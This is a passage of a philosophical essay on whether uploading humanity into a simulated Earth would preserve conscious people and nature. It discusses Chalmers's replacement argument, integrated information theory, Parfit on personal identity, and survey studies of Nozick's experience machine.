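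If our world is already a simulation, moving to a simulated Earth would put people in a second simulation inside the first. Bostrom notes that simulations can be stacked in this way, with a simulated computer running a further simulation. The computer holding the new Earth would be an object in our world, just as the herons on the estuary are part of it. People who want to stay are asking to remain in that world with the herons, whatever underlies it. Those who moved would still depend on whoever runs our world, and would also depend on whoever keeps the computer powered.

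## Whether the simulated people would be conscious and would be us

A simulated storm can soak a woman inside the simulation, but she feels wet only if she is conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) points out in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that people who argue that simulated rain feels wet to simulated people already assume that computation is enough for experience. If they are wrong, nobody in the simulation feels the rain.

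Even if the simulated woman really feels cold, wet and cross, she may not be the woman whose brain the operators scanned. She might be a new person who remembers that woman's life, while the original woman is dead. A mother who wants her children to live needs the simulated children to be conscious and to be her own children.

Being conscious here means having experiences of some kind. Seth uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition, that there is something it is like to be a conscious creature. It probably feels like something to be a bat and like nothing to be a stone. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system is organized, whatever its material. If functionalists are right about experience, consciousness is an organizational invariant, meaning that any system with the same organization would also have it, as with being a calculator. A good enough simulation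 of a person would then be conscious.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument for this comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. By a system's organization he means its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's state depends on the earlier states of the others and on inputs from outside. A brain and a silicon machine could share all of that. Chalmers supposes, in order to refute it, that a silicon machine organized exactly like him has no experience at all. He then imagines a series of brains leading from his own to the machine's:

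1. Surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every input just as the neuron would. Tiny converters turn chemical and electrical signals into digital ones and back again.
2. They replace the neuron next to it. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so the surgeons remove the converters between them.
3. They carry on outward until every neuron is a chip. The organization has stayed the same throughout, and so has the patient's behaviour.

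If the last brain in the series has no experience, experience must have disappeared at some point in the series. If it disappeared all at once, a single neuron would make the difference between a rich experience and none, and the surgeons could turn the experience on and off by swapping that neuron in and out. Chalmers knows of no fundamental law of nature that includes such a jump.

The alternative is that experience faded. Chalmers imagines a patient called Joe, about halfway through the series, watching a basketball game. The players' shirts look tepid pink to him and the crowd sounds like a distant rumble. But Joe has the same organization as someone who sees bright red and hears a roar, so he talks about the bright red and complains about the roar, and as far as anyone can tell from the workings of his brain, he believes what he says. He is rational and conscious, but wrong about nearly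 everything he is experiencing. Some blind people believe they can see, but their reasoning is impaired, and Joe's isn't. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that Joe's experience never faded, in which case the machine is conscious too.

Searle had imagined a different patient, who realizes that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient could not have this horrified realization, because a new belief has to appear somewhere in the workings of the brain, and by hypothesis those workings haven't changed.

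This would show that an upload has experiences, but perhaps not the same ones she had before. Birdsong might sound different to her. Chalmers's second argument addresses this possibility. If the man at one end of the series sees red and the machine at the other sees blue, then somewhere between them there must be two brains that differ noticeably in what they see but in no more than a tenth of their parts. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth beside the original, with a switch between them. Each time they flipped the switch, the patient's experience of an apple would change from red to blue or back, but he would notice nothing. If that is absurd, birdsong sounds the same to the upload as it always did.

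### Objections to the replacement argument

Chalmers argues that all this makes his view plausible, but doesn't claim to have proved it. Seth reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on biological material, the patient's experience would change as that material was removed, and people can undergo a change in experience without experiencing the change.

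Other critics doubt that anyone could carry out the replacement. Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, a gas that neurons use for signalling. It passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon substitute would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, interviewed in ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition*, makes a similar point about ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Replacing ATP with another molecule would require changing the rest of the cell too, because the cell depends on ATP's particular properties.

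Chalmers answers that if silicon cannot do a neuron's job, then no silicon machine shares the brain's organization, and his principle doesn't apply to it. That protects the principle, but a person deciding whether to be uploaded still wants to know whether the machine would be conscious.

A simulated Earth may avoid the difficulty, because its parts don't have to fit into living tissue and the program can simulate nitric oxide seeping through membranes. Carlsmith also thinks people are far too quick to infer from the trouble with replacement that biology is special. But without the gradual series, Chalmers can no longer argue step by step from the brain to the machine. Carlsmith finds the conclusion clearest for an imagined person whose brain is already a computer made of gold, which engineers rebuild in silver to run the same algorithm. The two sides disagree about whether a living brain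 resembles the gold one.

Mogensen, in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, accepts the series for the sake of argument and appeals to vagueness. Just as there may be no precise point at which a collection of sand grains becomes a heap, there may be none at which a brain stops being conscious. On that view, it could be indeterminate whether Joe is conscious, so he needn't have faint experiences that he mistakes for vivid ones. I find this hard to picture from Joe's point of view, but it is a possibility that Chalmers's two options don't cover.

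The last brain in Chalmers's series, which has a chip for every neuron, also differs from a program in which shared processors take turns updating a vast store of numbers. Chalmers tries to extend his argument to such a program with another series, in which tiny clerks replace the neurons and then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records, until one clerk does everything. He argues that if the marks on paper preserve the causal organization, the system has experiences, though the clerk is not the one having them.

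### Why some think only living things are conscious

Searle wouldn't have accepted Chalmers's conclusion about the single clerk. In Searle's example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols. His written answers satisfy the Chinese speakers outside, but he doesn't understand what he writes, and Searle concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding. Functionalists usually reply that the man is only part of the system. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the whole system understands Chinese.

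Seth's biological naturalism supports this resistance. He suggests that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and he doesn't insist that life must be carbon-based. Engineers separate software from hardware so that a program gives the same result on any machine, but Seth finds no such separation in brains. Some neurons, for example, seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals inside themselves, so their signalling is also part of their metabolism. Unlike computers, living cells continually rebuild their own material and boundaries.

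He also argues from what experience is like. On his account, the brain constantly predicts the state of the body to keep it alive, and emotions and moods are how this regulation feels. He speculates that beneath all other experience there may be a formless feeling of simply being alive.

An operator aiming for process-level fidelity could simulate the metabolism of every cell. Seth would still object, because simulated metabolism doesn't maintain anything physical. The chips would need technicians and electricity whether the simulated cells lived or died. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) makes a related thermodynamic argument that a mind's causal powers need a material that actively sustains them against decay.

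This is a real difference between a person and a program, but it is less clear why it should matter to experience. Seth makes a good case that life and mind go together in the animals we know. He accepts that his arguments don't disprove functionalism, and they leave open whether a mind could exist without the metabolism that has always accompanied it.

### The same behaviour without the experience

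The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) leads to a more precise objection. According to IIT, consciousness depends on the causal power a physical system has over itself as a whole, beyond that of its separate parts. Φ (phi) measures this additional power. A system that can be divided into separate parts without losing any causal power has a Φ of zero and no experience as a whole.

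Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to pairs of very simple systems in which one, a basic computer, simulates the other. In one pair, described in *Only what exists can cause* (2022), the simulated system has four logic gates and forms a single whole with some integrated information. The computer has 117 gates and reproduces everything the four gates do, but as a whole it has no integrated information. A few small groups of its gates have trivial causal structures, which would be the same whatever the computer was simulating. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, and possibly even our neurons, without having our experience.

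The result for the four gates is a calculation from IIT's principles, not a measurement of experience, so it can only be as convincing as those principles. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, find them unconvincing. In their view, a plausible theory of consciousness should help explain why we have the concept and why we talk about it. If IIT is true, a simulated philosopher with no experience could write the same books about consciousness as a physical one, for the same computational reasons, so it is hard to see how experience explains the physical philosopher's books. Bostrom and Shulman propose instead, very tentatively, that sufficiently accurate brain emulations would be conscious.

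IIT counts against consciousness in ordinary computers, but it doesn't require a biological brain. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that, under the theory, a silicon brain with a physical causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Someone who accepted IIT and still wanted to rescue humanity would therefore have to build a physically integrated artificial brain for each person and connect them all to a shared landscape. The landscape could run on ordinary computers, but any animal in it would need its own artificial brain to have experiences. The proposal would then look more like manufacturing ten billion people and an enormous number of animals than running a program.

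### What a conscious simulation would have to get right

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, set out what functionalists should claim in reply. They agree that matching someone's behaviour isn't enough, since a table listing every possible response could do that. On their account, the internal causal structure has to match, including how each relevant part would respond if somebody interfered with the others. The divisions between parts must also affect how the machine itself works, and not just be convenient labels for an observer.

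If some property of experience *Q*, such as being in pain, depends only on this structure *K*, and a simulation *M* has the same *K* as a brain *B*, then *Q*(*M*) = *Q*(*B*). Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. They add a version for imperfect copies. If the two structures differ by less than ε, and experience never changes by more than *L* times the change in structure, then the two experiences differ by less than *L*ε. A small error in a simulated neuron would then change the experience only slightly, provided that *L* isn't enormous, but nobody knows how large *L* is.

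Their theorem shows that calling something a simulation is no reason by itself to deny that it is conscious, so a critic has to name what is missing. It does not show that any computer has the right structure. Seth can name metabolism, and IIT's defenders can name physical integration. Kanai and Ma reply to IIT that treating the hardware gates as the basic units is itself a choice made from outside the system. The system's own units might be combinations of gates, and experience might exist at more than one scale at once. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), by contrast, takes the 117-gate computer to show that a simulation can reproduce a system's outputs without the causal structure that IIT requires, though that structure could in principle exist in other materials.

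A simulated Earth built to use little computation might not meet the functionalist's conditions for consciousness. An operator who wanted only observer-level fidelity might replace the man at the bus stop with a much simpler program that predicts what he would say. His neighbours would not notice, but the program would have none of his internal structure, so there would be no reason to think it had his experiences, even if functionalism were true.

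McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that both camps overestimate what the evidence shows and that agnosticism is the only justified position. That seems right about simulated people too. The replacement argument makes it hard to believe that silicon itself rules out experience, but it is much less certain that what holds for silicon neurons also holds for a program running on shared processors.

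We wouldn't learn much about whether simulated people are conscious by sending in a volunteer first. If her copy seemed dazed and couldn't follow a conversation, that would be a bad sign. But an accurate copy would say that she felt wonderful and that everyone should come, even if she felt nothing.

### Three ways in

Assume from here on that uploads are conscious. Whether they are the people they remember being depends partly on how the operators made them.

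On the psychological view of personal identity, a person continues as long as her memories, character and intentions carry on in the right way. On the biological view, she is a human organism and continues only as long as that organism lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is psychological connection rather than identity, and that the connection can hold without identity.

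Here is how the three positions apply to a woman entering the simulation:

| | A scan destroys her brain | Chips gradually replace her brain | A scan leaves her alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological view | She survives, if any reliable way of carrying her mind forward will do | She survives | She stays outside, and the upload is a second person |
| Biological view | She dies | She may live on with an artificial brain, but dies when her body does | She stays outside, and the upload is someone else |
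| Parfit | What matters continues | What matters continues | What matters continues in two people |

Destructive scanning interrupts her mental activity, but the interruption alone may not kill her. *Structural brain preservation* notes that surgeons can cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and that the patient's long-term memory and personality survive with little damage. Bostrom and Shulman accordingly compare uploading to waking from a coma. On the psychological view, the comparison supports the claim that she survives. But the surgical patient wakes up with the same brain, so a defender of the biological view can accept that the patient survives and still say that the scan kills her.

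Gradual replacement feels safer because the patient is awake and never seems to leave. But suppose the technicians keep each neuron they remove and later reassemble them in a living body. The woman who wakes up has the original brain and believes she is the patient. The replacement was just as smooth as before, but there are now two candidates for being the patient, and the gradualness doesn't settle which of them is.

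The hardest case for anyone who hopes to survive by uploading is a copy made while the original is still alive. Suppose a woman has a painless scan on Monday, and by that evening the upload is walking by the simulated estuary. The woman who walked out of the clinic is still in the physical town, where a flood will drown her on Thursday. She would naturally say that she is going to die and that somebody very like her is going to be fine. If she is right, it is strange to think she would have survived had the scanner killed her on Monday, because destroying her body seems an odd way to make the copy her.

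Many people conclude that destructive scanning is death as well. Parfit drew the opposite conclusion, partly from cases of division. If surgeons could transplant each half of a brain into a different body, and each half could support the whole mind, two people would wake up, both continuous with the patient. They can't both be her, because they are two different people. Yet she would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and a second success can hardly make the outcome as bad as death. So he argued that she can have what matters in survival without being identical to either of them. *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* reaches a similar result about the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe's proposal to join each half of a patient's brain to an artificial half and later separate them. The post compares the patient to an embryo that splits into twins. It answers "Maybe. Yes, and also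 no" to the question of whether he survived, but the answer to whether what matters to him continues may be a clear yes.

For the woman facing the flood, Parfit's view means that having a living copy is about as good as surviving. She may be unable to believe this, even if the argument seemed sound to her earlier. But she may also care about things that don't depend on her being there, such as somebody finishing her book and looking after her mother. The upload can finish the book, and it can look after her mother if she is in the simulation too.

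### What philosophers and neuroscientists think

In its 2020 survey, PhilPapers asked academic philosophers whether uploading, described as "brain replaced by digital emulation", would be "survival or death" (*Survey questions*). A little over half of those who answered accepted or leaned toward death, and a little over a quarter accepted or leaned toward survival.

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* cover 1,785 respondents, about 23 percent of the 7,685 philosophers invited. The question about uploading was one of 60 additional questions. The organizers put each of these to a random sixth of the respondents, but many others chose to answer them too, so about 1,100 people answered a typical additional question.

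The respondents could have chosen "death" because they think an emulation has no experiences, or because they think it is conscious but somebody else. A question about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter helps separate these reasons a little. On that question, 40 percent answered death and 35 percent survival. The rebuilt person has a living brain, so doubts about computers don't apply. A smaller share of philosophers called this death than called emulation death, which suggests that some of them object to the emulation being digital and not only to its being a copy, though the two questions had different groups of respondents.

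On personal identity, 44 percent favoured a psychological view and 19 percent a biological one, while 15 percent thought identity involves some further fact beyond psychology and biology. So the popularity of the psychological view doesn't extend to the idea that people would survive uploading.

Neuroscientists know more about whether a scan could capture a person's memories. In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them, including some who specialize in the physical traces of memory. Of the whole group, 70.5 percent agreed that the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections are the main things that maintain long-term memories. The respondents did not agree on which specific features matter or at what scale, so nobody can yet say how detailed a scan would have to be.

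In the survey, the median estimate of the chance that someone could extract memories from a cryopreserved brain was about 40 percent, according to Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead*. The median for emulating a whole brain from preserved tissue was also about 40 percent. Answers varied widely. These are expert guesses about whether a technology that doesn't exist yet would work. A neuroscientist could put the chance of emulation at 90 percent and still think that the emulation would feel nothing, or that the patient wouldn't have survived.

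### Copying everyone at once

Thought experiments about uploading usually involve one person, who may leave a family behind. A simulated Earth would also copy that person's family, neighbours and acquaintances.

Copying everyone makes an upload's life much better than copying her alone. A lone upload can no longer touch anyone she loves, and her husband may see her on a screen as a very good imitation of his late wife. If he is copied too, they both remember their wedding and can continue their relationship. Nobody in the simulation has a stronger claim than anyone else to be the original. If what matters to her includes these relationships, copying everyone preserves more of it. The exception would be families in which one person refuses, because the simulation would have to leave that person out or copy them without consent.

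Whether a copy is the original person doesn't depend on how many people are copied. If the biological view is correct, a destructive scan of the whole population kills everyone, and the deaths are harder to notice because the copies all recognize each other. A copied husband can confirm that his wife tells the same jokes, but not that she is the woman who married him, because his memory of the wedding was copied too.

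If the originals are still alive, there are two complete sets of relationships. Suppose a physical father and his daughter are caught in rising water. It may comfort him that a simulated man with his memories is putting a simulated girl to bed, and on Parfit's view it should comfort him a great deal, but the simulation does not rescue him or his daughter.

Children born in the simulation aren't copies of anyone, so the question of whether they survived the move doesn't arise. After a century or so, nearly everyone there would have been born there, and the dispute over personal identity would concern only their ancestors. For someone who mainly wants humanity to continue, survival may therefore be a problem only for the first generation. Consciousness would remain a problem for every later generation too, because a child born to people who feel nothing would presumably feel nothing either.

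### If nobody inside felt anything

If Seth or the defenders of IIT are right, even a perfect simulation of Earth would contain no conscious experience. The simulated people would still insist in lectures that they were conscious, just as they would go to work, fall out with their sisters and write poems.

The experiences of nature that people wanted to keep would all be gone. The lecturers would have inherited our memories and habits, so a psychological view that required only the right causal connections might count them as survivors. But hardly anyone who hopes to survive an operation would be satisfied with survival of that kind. Parents want their children to enjoy the summer, and these children would only behave as though they did. The fox would also lack the kind of life that made its company worth having, because nothing would ever frighten or please it.

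The simulation's language would go on changing, but nobody inside it would understand that language. In that respect the simulation would resemble an archive that kept adding to itself. A physical visitor might still learn from it how we cooked and what we found funny, and if the data were detailed enough, it might serve as a backup for rebuilding living people.

Most people don't think that oaks feel anything, and ecocentrists who value oaks don't suppose that they do. Simulated oaks would therefore lose no value by lacking experience. But a theory of consciousness wouldn't settle whether they have any of the value of living oaks.

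A world like this would also contain no suffering. Neither a simulated famine nor a tyrant who could never be removed would hurt anyone. For the people it was meant to save, it would be no better or worse than extinction. An outside observer would have a hard time telling that the rescue had failed, because everyone in the simulation would keep reporting that it had worked.

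## Whether it is enough that nobody notices the difference

Suppose the functionalists are right, and the woman from the estuary wakes up in the simulation conscious and still herself. The water is as cold as ever and the herons are where she left them. Even if she never has an experience that she wouldn't have had on the physical Earth, she may still have lost something if she cares about anything besides how her life feels from the inside.

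### Nozick's machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the standard test of that assumption in *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagined a machine that can give people any experience they like. A customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing that she is really writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose her next two years of experiences from a large library. Anyone else can plug in too, so she doesn't need to stay out for their sake.

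Nozick expected us to refuse to plug into his experience machine, and he suggested three reasons. We want to do things, not only have the experience of doing them. We also want to be people of a certain sort, and he thought someone who had spent years in the machine would be neither brave nor cowardly, just an "indeterminate blob". Finally, the machine would confine us to a man-made reality, "a world no deeper or more important than that which people can construct".

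Nozick then imagined more machines to supply what the experience machine lacked. A transformation machine could make the customer brave before she got into the tank, and a result machine could produce whatever effects she would have had on the world. These didn't satisfy him either, because we wouldn't be living our own lives if we relied on them. He concluded that perhaps we want to live our own lives in contact with reality.

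In 1989 Nozick revised the story so that the customer enters for life and forgets having done so. He also made clear that he was asking only whether life in the machine could be the best kind of life, not whether it would be better than a dreadful one, such as a life of torture. Somebody could therefore agree with his whole argument and still enter a simulation to escape a catastrophe.

### A shared world with choices in it

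The user of Nozick's experience machine is alone and deceived, and she doesn't really do anything. But a simulated Earth would be full of other people, and everyone there could know they were in a simulation and act as freely as we do.

Nozick considered a shared version, in which everyone floats in the same tank and the machine gives each person a matching part of one illusion. He thought this might be less objectionable, but he still objected to it because we want the world we share to be actual. However, the people in his tank are passive, and he doubted that they would make any choices. A woman on a simulated Earth who sits up all night with a sick neighbour has chosen to do so, and she has comforted somebody who needed it. If she often does such things, she is kind in the ordinary sense, so her character is not indeterminate.

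So the wish to do things and the wish to be a certain sort of person give people little reason to reject this kind of simulation, unless their life's work lies outside it. A man who has spent twenty years bringing eels back to a river could go on counting eels inside the simulation, but he could no longer help the eels in the real river. If the simulation has only observer-level fidelity, it may contain no eels between his counts.

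Telling people that they live in a simulation removes another of Nozick's complaints about the experience machine, that it gives its users false beliefs. A resident who knows that her estuary is a computer process isn't deceived about it, and she can call it real if Chalmers is right about virtual objects.

The complaint about a man-made reality is harder to answer. A defender of the simulation could say that its engineers would copy the heron, not invent it. With process-level fidelity, simulated species would go on evolving in ways nobody had planned, and a naturalist might find things that surprised the engineers. The simulation would then have far more depth than Nozick's library of experiences, but that depth would still be limited. A biologist who looked closely enough at a simulated cell would reach a level that the engineers had only approximated, and beyond it she would be studying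 their decisions.

Many people like wild places partly because nobody made them or is in charge of them. Even the most faithful simulated forest exists because somebody decided to run it, and it will stop if they change their mind. This complaint would still apply if a machine had built the simulation instead of a person.

### What people choose when somebody asks them

For decades philosophers assumed that most people would refuse the machine, and they treated this as a decisive argument against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. A few of them later began asking people whether they would refuse.

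The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that the refusals came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In a study published in 2010, he therefore reversed the story, asking 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along and to say whether they would want to leave it. A third of them heard nothing about their life outside, a third heard that they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and the rest heard that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

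In a reversed story, however, the machine is the status quo. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to avoid bias in either direction. He gave each of a group of first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven versions of the story. In the most careful version, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, with nearly all his best times in the machine. He must now choose one life for good. Because he has lived both, neither is the status quo.

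In a 2018 study described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel much better without altering what they perceive.

In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) objected to the story about Boris because Boris would have a much better time in the machine, so people who care about reality might still think he should give it up for so much pleasure. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and put it to 81 people recruited online.

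| Choice | Share choosing the machine or pill |
|---|---|
| De Brigard: stay in the machine or leave for a life not described (24 students) | 46% |
| De Brigard: stay in the machine or leave for prison (24 students) | 87% |
| De Brigard: stay in the machine or leave for Monaco (24 students) | 50% |
| Weijers: enter Nozick's machine (79 students) | 16% |
| Weijers: Boris, much happier in the machine (77 students) | 55% |
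| Hindriks and Douven: enter the machine | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven: take the pill | 53% |
| Rowland: Boris, equally happy either way (81 people online) | 10% |

De Brigard's results are weaker evidence of bias than they may seem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13 percent of students chose reality when asked to imagine they were already connected, but it doesn't mention that these students were told their real lives were in prison. Among students told nothing about their lives outside, just over half wanted to leave, and the result for the Monaco group differed by only one person.

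People were more reluctant to leave the machine when leaving meant a complete break. In another version, De Brigard told students that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, and 59 percent preferred to stay. The philosopher Basil Smith put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, stressing that they would have to start their lives over, and 71 percent preferred to stay.

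Weijers's surveys allow a rough estimate of how much status quo bias matters. Between Nozick's original story and the most careful story about Boris, the share choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, breaks this rise into steps. Removing distractions from the story added 16 points, asking about a stranger added 12, and making the stranger used to both lives added another 12. The step aimed directly at the status quo therefore accounts for less than a third of the change. Weijers tentatively puts the effect of status quo bias at 25 percent, with a question mark on either side of the number, and wonders whether most of that is really people's wish to keep their relationships. (Philosophers also dispute whether preferring what one already has is always a bias.)

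Some people refused Nozick's machine because they didn't accept the scenario. In Weijers's survey, about a third of those who refused rejected part of it, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Philosophical training doesn't seem to help much. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that philosophers also gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the scenario. Among those who chose reality, 46 percent of the philosophers and 39 percent of the others had ignored or embellished the instructions.

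Bias and misreading don't fully explain the preference for reality. About 45 percent of Weijers's students wanted Boris to choose reality, although he was used to both lives and would enjoy reality much less.

Rowland's version of the story is the closest to a faithful simulation of the Earth, which would include influenza and rain and be no more pleasant than the original. When the machine offered no additional pleasure, 73 of the 81 participants chose reality for Boris. Critics point out that Rowland gave participants no way to say that the two lives were equally good. He replies that he asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference.

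The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another objection, called the freebie problem. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it when they lose nothing by it, so the result doesn't show that people value reality very much. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of hedonism, but the same reasoning is good advice for someone choosing between the physical Earth and a copy where she would be equally happy. If she loses nothing by keeping the physical Earth, she should keep it, even if she is almost convinced that only happiness matters. The advice no longer applies when staying has a drawback, such as a high risk of dying.

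Hindriks and Douven also offered people a pill that would improve their general functioning, and 89 percent said they would take it. This suggests that many people will accept an artificial improvement in how they feel if they can stay in the same world. But a pill is also much more familiar than a tank full of electrodes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from contact with reality.

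### Other people, places and herons

Other people clearly matter to the choice. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) offered 140 American adults a permanent place in a machine with simulated versions of their favourite people, and 42 percent thought it best for themselves to accept. He told another 101 that their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and could never be contacted again, inside or outside. Of this group, 68 percent would accept, although their company would still be only simulated.

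Weijers concludes that home is mainly people and not place. His survey doesn't support the part about place, because nobody in it had to choose between the two. He only asked the audience at his talk to imagine choosing. In one example, every other human has gone, and you can either stay in familiar surroundings or enter a machine that simulates your friends. He expects you to choose the friends, and many people probably would. But a simulated Earth would offer both the friends and a copy of the surroundings, so someone who chose the friends would still have to decide what she thought of the copy.

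In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) suggests that aversion to risk also affects people's answers. He points to Second Life, an online virtual world whose users find meaning and fulfilment there. They know it is virtual, share it with others and act in it, which fits the idea that these three features remove much of what is wrong with Nozick's tank. But the users still have bodies, homes and weather outside Second Life, so their case doesn't show that a virtual world would be enough on its own.

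All these studies leave out the effect on other living things, which matters a great deal to people who want to stay. Weijers and Rowland asked what would be best for the person choosing and told people to ignore the effects on everyone else. Entering the machine also doesn't kill any wildlife in any of the stories. So a person could sincerely advise Boris to plug in and still be appalled by a plan to replace the estuary.

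### Nature on a screen

Researchers have also studied what artificial nature does for people now. In 2008 the psychologist Peter Kahn and his colleagues put 90 people under mild stress and measured how quickly their heart rates came down afterwards. Some sat by a window with a view of nature, some by a large plasma screen showing the same view live, and the rest by a blank wall. Heart rates recovered faster by the window than by the wall, but the screen did no better than the wall. People who looked out of the window for longer also tended to calm down faster, but those who looked at the screen for longer did not.

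Newer displays can do more. In 2020 Matthew Browning and colleagues combined the results of six experiments that compared natural settings with simulated versions of them. Being outdoors improved people's good moods more than the simulations did, but both eased bad moods by about the same amount. For someone who can't leave a hospital bed, a virtual wood may well be worth having.

These experiments tested physical people who were looking at displays and knew they would go home afterwards. A simulated woman has only her simulated body, and if the program models it accurately, her heart will slow beside a simulated window just as it would have beside a physical one. Kahn's disappointing result with a screen therefore gives no reason to think that a simulated wood would fail to calm her. Nor would an excellent result with a headset show that she had everything she wanted from a wood, because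 the participants' real woods still existed.

Kahn's worry about what he calls environmental generational amnesia applies more directly to a simulated Earth. He argues that each generation takes the natural world of its childhood as normal, even if that world is already badly damaged, so people fail to see how much has gone. An operator short of computing power could take advantage of this by simulating slightly fewer beetles in every generation, until the woods had hardly any, without anyone inside complaining.

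### Three accounts of well-being

Whether the woman is worse off if she never notices the difference depends partly on what makes a life go well for the person living it, and philosophers answer that question in three main ways.

Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. Winning a prize is good for you because it pleases you, and an event that never affects your experience can't be good or bad for you. So for someone who wants to remain in the biosphere, a perfect simulation would be as good as the physical Earth, and a simulation without toothache would be better. Hedonists should also want the operators to lie to her about being in a simulation if the truth would upset her and nobody would ever find out. This implication is uncomfortable, although a hedonist could reasonably reply that operators who lie about this will probably lie about other things.

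According to desire accounts, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. On the usual version, she gets what she wants only if the world really is the way she wants it to be, whatever she believes. Someone who wants cold water and good company can have both in the simulation, but someone who wants a particular group of herons to go on nesting won't get what she wants if moving into the simulation leads to their deaths.

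The desire account is often thought to escape Nozick's argument, since most people want contact with reality and the experience machine frustrates that desire. But some people want to plug in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on a desire account they would be better off in the machine, which conflicts with the common judgement that life there is not good. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions whether desire accounts escape the argument.

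Desire theorists have a further difficulty with wishes about distant things. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease that seems fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to be cured. Much later, after Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger is cured, and Parfit never hears of it. It is hard to believe that the cure makes Parfit's life go better. Many desire theorists therefore count only desires about one's own life. If they are right, the woman's wish for herons to nest here after the last human has died may have nothing to do with her well-being. But she still wants it, so a simulation could leave her well-being untouched and deprive her of something she cared about more than her well-being.

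Objective list accounts hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. An open, shared simulation could provide these, but a secret one would leave its residents ignorant of a very large fact about their lives. The lists differ on whether they include nature. The legal philosopher John Finnis includes life, play and aesthetic experience but does not list nature separately. Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities includes being able to live in relation to animals, plants and the natural world. Living with conscious simulated foxes might provide at least part of that, but it is less clear what would count as living in relation to simulated moss.

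On this point, Nozick belongs with the objective list theorists. He says that connection with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. Someone who doesn't already agree will want an argument for putting it on the list, and the only support his experience machine thought experiment provides is our reluctance to enter the machine.

### Wanting the forest, and wanting to believe in it

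Wanting a forest to exist is different from wanting to believe that it does. People sometimes overlook this difference when they defend a perfect simulation by saying that it would satisfy every desire its inhabitants had, since they would believe that everything they cared about was still there.

Suppose a man gives money every month to protect a rainforest he will never visit, and the charity sends him photographs. One year the directors let loggers in but keep sending him old photographs. He is as contented as before, but he hasn't got what he paid for, because he wanted the forest to be protected, not just to believe that it was.

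We can test which of the two he wants by offering him a choice. Either the forest survives but he will believe that loggers have felled it, or they fell it but he will believe that it survives. A man who wanted only the comforting belief would choose to have the forest felled. If he chooses to save it, he accepts years of needless grief, which is strong evidence that he cares about the trees.

Nozick makes a similar point about happiness. We would not want our children's happiness to depend on deception, with friends who only pretended to admire their work and partners who were secretly unfaithful. A person living like that enjoys his marriage because he thinks it is good, but he wants it to be good, and merely thinking so does not satisfy that want.

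Most people seem to think that a person's welfare depends at least partly on what is real, even if that person never notices the difference. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino reports an experiment on choosing for others in which 42 percent of participants treated another person's welfare as independent of what that person believed, 29 percent gave weight to both beliefs and reality, and 22 percent treated beliefs as all that mattered. This is evidence about how people think of welfare, and they may be mistaken, but it makes it risky to assume that a convincing appearance would satisfy people who want to stay.

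### Moved while asleep

The distinction matters most if nobody tells the residents. Suppose that one night in March, machines scan everyone on Earth as they sleep, destroying their bodies, and then dismantle the biosphere for its materials. Assume that the woman survives the scan and never discovers what happened. She wakes in the simulation at her usual time, walks down to the water and thinks that the herons are early this year.

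A hedonist has to say that nothing bad has happened to her. Her mornings are as pleasant as they would have been, and so are everybody else's. The hedonist can still object to the plan if the herons or other animals suffered, or if they would have had pleasant lives that the simulation doesn't replace. But on this view, a painless replacement that kept total pleasure the same would not in itself be a loss.

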